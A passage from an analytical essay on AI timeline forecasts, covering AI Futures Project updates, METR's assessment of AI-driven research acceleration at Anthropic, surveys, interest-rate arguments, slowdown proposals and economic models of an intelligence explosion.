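By April 2026 their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had stayed on the faster trend, so both shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. On a steady exponential trend, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

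The forecast date depends heavily on the required horizon, which nobody can measure and forecasters have to guess. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project replaced Kokotajlo's inputs with Lifland's one at a time. Using Lifland's slightly longer doubling time, an input that METR's data can help settle, moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder four months later, from June to October 2028. Using his much longer required horizon as well moved it another fourteen months, to December 2029.

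### A forecast from coding speed

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project doubted that any finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, and it had added two other forecasting methods. It prefers the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1, the extra speed, grows exponentially.

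A simple version of the model needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (present uplift − 1))

The table counts from August 2026 and shows how the date moves with other inputs.

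| Present uplift | Doubling time of the extra speed | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | 4.25 | 42 months | February 2030 |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 6.6 | 66 months | February 2032 |

Lowering the present uplift from 2 to 1.2 removes four-fifths of the extra speed but adds only a year, because exponential growth soon makes up the loss. Doubling the doubling time doubles the wait. The threshold matters least. Raising it to 32, its value in the median case of the project's full model, would add less than four months.

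The evidence for the first two inputs is poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Taken at face value, those two surveys imply that the extra speed doubled every two months. The forecasters raised the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo raised it to 5, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

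If employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same proportion, the doubling time is still correct. But the earlier survey covered only some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and its figure is a median, while the later survey's is a geometric mean. These differences may account for some of the apparent growth.

The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level expected of a company with an Automated Coder. Short revenue trends are risky to extend. Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's growth in early 2026, if it continued, would make its revenue as large as world economic output by early 2028. The AI Futures Project therefore assumed slower growth than Anthropic had recently achieved.

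All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate groups, because the same few people chose all the inputs. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's prediction before he chose his inputs. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the full model's forecast was overconfident, and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

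### How well AI 2027 has held up

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the future in detail in *AI 2027*, so they can compare their scenario with events. Early in 2026 they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

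The average combines very uneven results. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that when the overall figure was 65%, uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted level. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. In the August grading, the forecasters attribute part of the low uplift score to the starting point, since they now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. That explanation means their original estimate of the most relevant quantity was wrong. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects, which did not appear to have happened by August.

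Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

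Todd's results are a good reason not to treat the latest date as the most careful one. They are weaker evidence about which long-range forecast is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's results about as well as people who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong by decades about when transformative AI will arrive.

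### The November 2026 revision

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

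They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods for dating the Superhuman AI Researcher give a range of about a year and a half:

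| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growing help from AI for each point gained on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
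| Speed-up reported by staff, continued exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Of these methods, only the full model accounts for automation speeding up progress any further, so the forecast doesn't require an intelligence explosion to have begun already. It depends on the recent trend being real, and most of the evidence for that trend comes from one company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually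 slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is.

Anthropic's employees now estimate that the latest internal model makes them about 12 times as productive. In the simple uplift model, that figure would put the Automated Coder four months away. METR treated the estimate as very weak evidence because the employees gave quick answers in informal polls, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

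A hypothetical example shows how much the November revision depends on abandoning the August model. Suppose someone trusted that model and gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR's method would certainly detect a real speed-up of that size, but had a 20% chance of reporting one when the true figure was much lower. After reading METR's report, that person should give the speed-up only about a 17% chance. The forecasters revised their view much more because they now think their model was wrong, although they have not been able to establish why.

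In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says some people are overreacting and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Larger groups generally give later dates than the AI Futures Project, but most of their published forecasts are older than METR's report. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that all tasks would be automated by 2047, but their date for the automation of all occupations was 2116.

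On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the dates depend on how AGI is defined. *Futures of Intelligence* (Wesney, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the forecast was February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for "general AI". The second question is stricter and includes a test of whether a machine can assemble a model car. Robots' inability to do this might delay the second date by years without delaying automated AI research. Wesney also reports that a panel of 43 superforecasters gave AGI only a 12% chance by 2043, which looks hard to defend given the errors that Todd found.

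A list of forecasts compiled by jdinkla includes a May 2026 forecast that combines those of several forecasting sites. Its median for AGI is 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised their estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, because models had become so good at large software tasks with easily checked results.

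| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, with no deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | "General AI", including physical skills | Median July 2033 |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
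| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |

These milestones all describe what AI can do, not its effects. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander separately estimates the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. A school or regulator might therefore have several years to adapt after the milestone in his forecast, unless AI had become dangerous by then.

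The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that answers new questions every few months. The first round, in 2025, asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 to describe AI progress, a description that includes AI compressing years of research into days or weeks. The average expert answered 23%, which is not quite the same as giving rapid progress a 23% probability. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel again forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, and also forecast AGI and METR's time horizons. Because the institute asks the same people repeatedly, a changed answer is less likely to come from a change in who replied.

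Economists are much more cautious about AI's economic effects. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Even if AI progressed rapidly by 2030, only people from the AI industry expected economic growth of more than 4% a year. The economists may be wrong, but their answers show that a person can expect very capable AI by 2030 without expecting it to transform the economy by then.

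### Whether benchmark progress carries over to work

Ege Erdil, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, can accept that AI is improving rapidly on benchmarks and still keep his median forecast of 2045 for remote work. According to Epoch AI, he and Lifland disagree largely about how informative benchmarks are. If benchmarks leave out the hardest parts of a job, AI could score almost perfectly on them while people still did most of the work.

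The Remote Labor Index tests that claim better than most benchmarks. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its older Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

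This is strong evidence that AI is improving at more than artificial exercises. If the odds of success grew by the same factor again, the score would reach about 95% by the end of 2027. But the remaining projects are probably harder, and the index leaves out work that requires talking to clients or managing a team, which Erdil's forecast includes. Even so, he would now have to explain why the omitted work will take nearly two decades when agents went from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

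The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks records from inside AI companies favour slower forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these records with *AI 2027* and with extensions of METR's graph. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time on OpenAI's real research work grew much more slowly than in either forecast. Naam also finds a gap in Google's data, and blames the messiness of ordinary work.

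Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while the AI Futures Project relies mainly on Anthropic. Both sets of findings could be right if models are improving twice as fast on tasks with clear answers but much more slowly on messy research. The Automated Coder could then still arrive early, but the Superhuman AI Researcher would take longer, because a researcher has to decide what is worth trying when nobody knows the answer.

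### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong about the future, so some economists look for forecasts in market prices. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect transformative AI should save less, because it would either make them rich enough to need savings less or kill them before they could use their savings. Borrowers would then have to offer higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Long-term real rates were low when the economists first published the argument in January 2023, so they concluded that markets did not expect either outcome in the next thirty years.

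Suppose a thirty-year bond pays a real 2% a year, and lenders then decide there is a 20% chance that everyone will be either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters before it is repaid. They now value the repayment only 80% as highly, so the rate has to rise to about 2.8%. With a 50% chance, it has to rise to about 4.4%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is nearly certain. They are weaker evidence against investors seeing a 20% chance, because heavy government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates by 0.8 points.

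In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how US bonds moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. If the theory is right, the releases made investors expect less growth, or think that extinction and extreme wealth were less likely. Someone who expects transformative AI soon would not predict either reaction, but two years of releases is a small sample, and other news was moving the same markets.

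Critics also question whether the theory fits how people save. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs very soon may save more, which would push interest rates down. Traders who disagree with the market may be unable to correct it, because a bet on higher rates could lose money for years before it paid off, and nobody could spend the winnings after extinction.

MacAskill and Davidson's argument for saving depends on the market being wrong. A donor who trusts market prices should doubt both the early arrival of transformative AI and the enormous returns that MacAskill and Davidson expect.

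### Forecasts that depend on policy

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so a reader has to account for the chance of one. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody intervenes, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond then. The overall chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is then 45%. If an organisation raised the chance of a slowdown from 25% to 35%, the overall chance would fall to 39%.

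This example assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI is progressing. But a frightening jump in capability might persuade companies or governments to slow development. A slowdown would then be most likely when AI would otherwise arrive early, and the true chance of arrival by 2027 would be lower than calculated. If the jump instead made the leading companies more afraid of losing the race, the chance would be higher.

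Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for all the leading AI developers to slow down voluntarily. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the idea. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for an international effort to develop the tools to control the pace of AI development.

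On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring this with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It had already published its own record and, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, asked other companies to do the same.

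Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the agreed limit by leaving its model's basic text prediction unchanged, yet make the model far more capable through more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

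Companies would therefore need a broader set of tests, and someone they all trusted to run them and judge the safeguards. METR could probably do part of this soon, because it already has staff who have worked inside the companies. An international inspectorate with legal powers would take much longer to create. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, it will come too late to affect the first automated researchers unless a voluntary agreement delays their development.

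## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

If AI companies build automated researchers in 2027, AI progress might keep getting faster, in an intelligence explosion, or speed up once and then slow down as discoveries get harder. A regulator founded in 2026 could perhaps catch up after a short burst of progress, but an intelligence explosion might be over before the regulator had hired its staff.

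The feedback loop starts when a company uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest new training methods. Some of the methods work, so the company can train a better model on the same chips and give that model the next round of research. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. But each round uses up some of the easier discoveries, so the next improvement takes more research than the last.

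Many writers call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. According to METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), some people mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or research that runs without people. AI met the loosest definition years ago. Ord gives the example of an AI system at Google DeepMind that found a slightly faster way to multiply matrices, which might make the next generation of chips 0.1% faster.

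### A simple model of the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the longer paper that METR's note introduces, starts from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and applies it to algorithmic efficiency, A. A rises when a company needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By this measure, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, based on the fall in computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an early language model.

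In the model, the yearly rise in A depends on its present level and on research input, R:

yearly rise in A = A^(1−b) × R^c

The exponent c measures how much extra research speeds up discovery, and b measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^c ÷ A^b

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy chips. If AI did all the research, R would also rise with A, because better algorithms would let the same chips do more research. If R doubles whenever A doubles, A's growth rate is proportional to A^(c−b), so growth accelerates only if c is greater than b.

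The table sets b at 1 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes six months. Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger.

| c | Length of each doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times the one before | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | Same as the one before | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times the one before | 21 months | 10 years |

With c at 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 times as long as the first, or just under four years. Software can't improve infinitely, so at some point c would have to fall or b would have to rise. With c at 0.8, progress never stops but keeps slowing down.

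The starting speed can matter more than whether growth accelerates. If automated researchers cut the first doubling to one month, ten doublings would take about 20 months even with c at 0.8. That is faster than the accelerating case in the table, although economists would not call it an explosion. Ord made a similar complaint in his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that the theory can show whether growth is exponential or faster, but seldom whether the doubling time is a week or a decade.

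### Forethought's estimates and the three loops

Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the ratio of c to b in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their best guess was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A ratio above 1 means acceleration, so their best guess implies an explosion, but their range also allows for progress that slows down. They expected the ratio to fall as software approached its limits, which would end the explosion. They gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Ord summarizes Davidson's view as five years of progress in one, followed by a plateau.

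These figures cover only software. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data, and companies use them on the chips they already have.
- In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips, which factories then have to make.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and produce more chips.

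The software loop is the fastest because a company can use a new algorithm as soon as the company has tested it and trained a model with it. A new chip design has to be manufactured first, and a new factory needs land, electricity and specialised machines. The slower loops would therefore give governments more warning, and officials can count factories more easily than they can inspect algorithms. An institution that takes five years to build might be ready in time to regulate an explosion driven by chip production, but would probably be too late for one driven by software.

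Cunningham and colleagues add a feedback loop that is already running and doesn't require AI to design or make anything physical. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data. Even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, the money it brings in could keep progress accelerating. But this financial loop depends on customers and investors, so a crash in AI shares would weaken it.

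### Whether ideas get harder too quickly

In agriculture, semiconductors and other industries, steady progress has required ever more researchers. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that the same is probably true of AI. They find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last.

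This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Discoveries get harder whenever b is above zero, but growth still accelerates if c is above b, meaning that better AI adds research effort faster than problems get harder.

Cunningham and colleagues try to test this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score. They estimate that raising the score by one point takes roughly a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort to keep up the pace. The feedback loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they calculate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They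 conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

The conclusion is sensitive to the growth rates. In one cited estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If efficiency grew that fast and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a 9% gain would be enough. If research effort grew tenfold while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 32%. Research effort may well be growing faster than assumed, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

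Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply only about 1.7 times. If the loop's strength grows exponentially, Naam's estimate requires about three doublings and Cunningham and colleagues' less than one. These are estimates rather than measurements, but even the higher one offers little comfort to someone whose project needs twenty years.

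### Whether experiments would hold AI back

AI research needs chips to test ideas as well as people to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. A million automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips.

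How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose thinking and experiments start out equally important, and a company gets a thousand times as much thinking but no new chips. Its total research input rises about 270-fold if the elasticity is 2, but less than doubles if the elasticity is 0.5.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, using data on how leading AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing as relative prices changed. If research depends on total computing power, the elasticity is about 2.6, so automated researchers could largely make up for scarce chips. If it depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size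 of its largest models, the elasticity is about zero, and a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion almost at once.

The second specification assumes that experiments need more computing power as models grow. That is realistic for discoveries that work only at a large scale, but less so for those that researchers can first test on a small model. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's findings inconclusive. The group suggests that companies could settle the question by randomly giving some teams more staff or more computing power, but admits this would be expensive. Managers could more cheaply estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

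A company could also get more from its chips by having AI choose better experiments and stop failing ones early. Infobae reports that METR's investigators saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But they had little confidence in this conclusion because they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. The supply of chips may be enough for today's mix of people and AI but far too small for a workforce a thousand times larger.

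### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people have accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion on too little evidence. In an interview for Into AI Safety, he defined the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of humans. Its supporters usually mean growth so fast that intelligence would, in theory, become infinite by a particular date.

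In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, physical resources to run short, and the slowest part of the research process to hold back the rest. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has tended to produce only linear gains in what computers can do, for example in their chess ratings.

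The last objection fits the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen by about the same number of points each time companies have multiplied their computing power by a given factor. But the size of a point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI made each point half as large, each would add half as much to research productivity and take half as much work to gain, so the loop would be just as strong. The index could therefore rise steadily during an explosion, provided each point increased research productivity enough.

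Thorstad agrees with the philosopher David Chalmers that people could replace "intelligence" with performance on a hundred reasoning tests and have much the same worry, so he doesn't rest his case on the difficulty of defining it. He also acknowledges that other researchers have built models that give different results. He is more critical of people who answer him with a "weak singularity hypothesis", in which AI improves without accelerating and needn't go far beyond human ability. He thinks this is a different claim that its supporters should defend separately.

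Thorstad is right that the claims are different, but much of the case for direct safety work needs only a weaker claim. Five years of progress in one year, followed by a plateau, would not be a singularity by Thorstad's definition. But a treaty designed for the AI of 2027 would still have to deal, by 2028, with AI otherwise expected in 2032. His argument is a stronger objection to refusing to fund slow projects because AI is expected to become almost infinitely capable soon after it can do research.

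### Ord's doubts about automated research

Ord considers an explosion credible but unlikely. He told 80,000 Hours that AI research involves much more than programming and simple experiments, including deciding on a strategy and finding new designs when nobody knows what the solution will look like. In July he saw little evidence that AI could do this. He thought even instantaneous programming might not bring AGI much closer, because major breakthroughs might still be needed.

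Cunningham and colleagues show how a partial speed-up could run out. Suppose AI is good at improving kernels, the small programs that tell chips how to do their calculations. If a company's kernels already use 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can make them at most twice as efficient. Progress then slows again unless AI can also improve the next bottleneck, such as the model's basic design.

Ord thinks the speed-up depends heavily on whether AI progress comes mainly from hill climbing (many small changes that each make a system a little better) or from rare creative ideas. If hill climbing is enough, he accepts that growth could be explosive. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how much small changes can achieve together. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have made training 33 times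 faster, an average of about 4% each.

METR used the contest to compare AI with people. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, to gain each further 1% of speed, and that they spend most of that time on ideas that fail. It then let six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 for each run. At the estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would gain about 4%. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable, but many were unoriginal. The results support Ord's view of AI in mid-2026, although they come from one small task and companies have since released better models.

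The main reply to Ord draws on AI's progress in mathematics. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that groundbreaking results in mathematics began to arrive one after another once OpenAI upgraded to a better base model. He thinks the same could happen in deep learning as soon as 2027, since researchers in that field have often missed simple insights for years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also compares AI research to mathematics, where AI has combined great persistence with good ideas that people had overlooked. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics, with much faster progress within a year or two.

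Ord had anticipated part of this reply by distinguishing between proving a statement and inventing a new branch of mathematics, such as information theory, that lets people ask new questions. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which makes it harder to argue that AI can't produce the ideas a difficult proof requires. But a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, while testing a new way to train AI may require a large experiment. AI's success in mathematics therefore makes a shortage of ideas less likely but doesn't change the shortage of chips.

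Ord also thinks a temporary speed-up would be dangerous. If one company were a year ahead of another and made five years of progress in a year, its lead would grow to about five years, measured at the earlier pace of progress. Society would also miss the chance to learn from the mistakes of intermediate models. Car regulators could study low-speed accidents before anyone drove fast, but AI regulators might see only the first and last models of the speed-up.

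### Signs that progress has accelerated

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) compared several trend lines on four measures of AI capability by testing how well each line predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. This is evidence that a new technique can accelerate progress without AI doing much of the research.

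OpenAI's pretraining record provides a more recent sign. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text before it is taught particular skills. The loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the results in mathematics came at about 0.76. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction usually needs more computing power than the last.

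The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier period was slow. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mainly through reasoning and other training after the pretraining stage. The loss record therefore doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

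OpenAI attributes most of the faster fall to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. The record is therefore good evidence of acceleration in pretraining but weak evidence that AI caused it.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may rate their own work too highly.

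Even an accurate share wouldn't be enough to work out the effect on progress. If people would otherwise have done that 26% of the work, handing it to Claude lets them do about 1.35 times as much of the rest. Whether the company's models then improve 1.35 times as fast depends on how good Claude's work is, and on whether progress was limited by people or by chips. The share also leaves out Claude's help with work led by people, which may be large, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI assistance still contributes more than fully autonomous work.

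The effect of AI on coding speed is hard to measure. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found signs that newer models do speed programmers up, though the trial probably understated the benefit because keen AI users avoided taking part.

Surveys inside AI companies are more likely to overstate how much AI speeds up research. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected to the survey's small sample, its question framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

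Counting code is a way to measure productivity without asking people for their impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa nevertheless argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Another note warns against trusting automatic tests, because software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed them.

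METR's November investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI has caused an acceleration. The investigators reached their estimate of about 80% largely by ruling out other causes. They were confident that the company's training compute had not begun to grow faster. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, a hiring spree, new data or a major breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. On METR's figures, Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and would have been improving them only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

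This reasoning is only as good as its list of alternatives, and readers can't check much of it because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some critics think spending on computing power explains Anthropic's progress, since that spending is growing even faster. METR's finding about training doesn't fully rule this out, because a company can also spend more on experiments and on running its AI researchers. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case for acceleration is much clearer when analysts include Anthropic's unreleased models, so outsiders testing METR's conclusion lack some of the most important data.

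### What would separate the causes

A company could directly test how much a better model adds to research by randomly assigning its research teams to work with either its newest model or an older one for several months. It would give both groups the same chips and compare how much their discoveries improved a standard training run. Cunningham and colleagues found this contribution the hardest number to estimate. The company would lose some progress in the teams with the older model, so it might run the test only if a regulator required it.

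Comparing companies could also help identify the cause of a speedup. A new technique such as reasoning usually spreads to competitors and should eventually speed them all up. If the cause is access to the best automated researchers, the companies with the strongest internal models should pull further ahead. Within each company, progress should come sooner on tasks that a computer can check, such as making kernels faster, than on tasks that depend on expensive experiments, such as finding a new model design.

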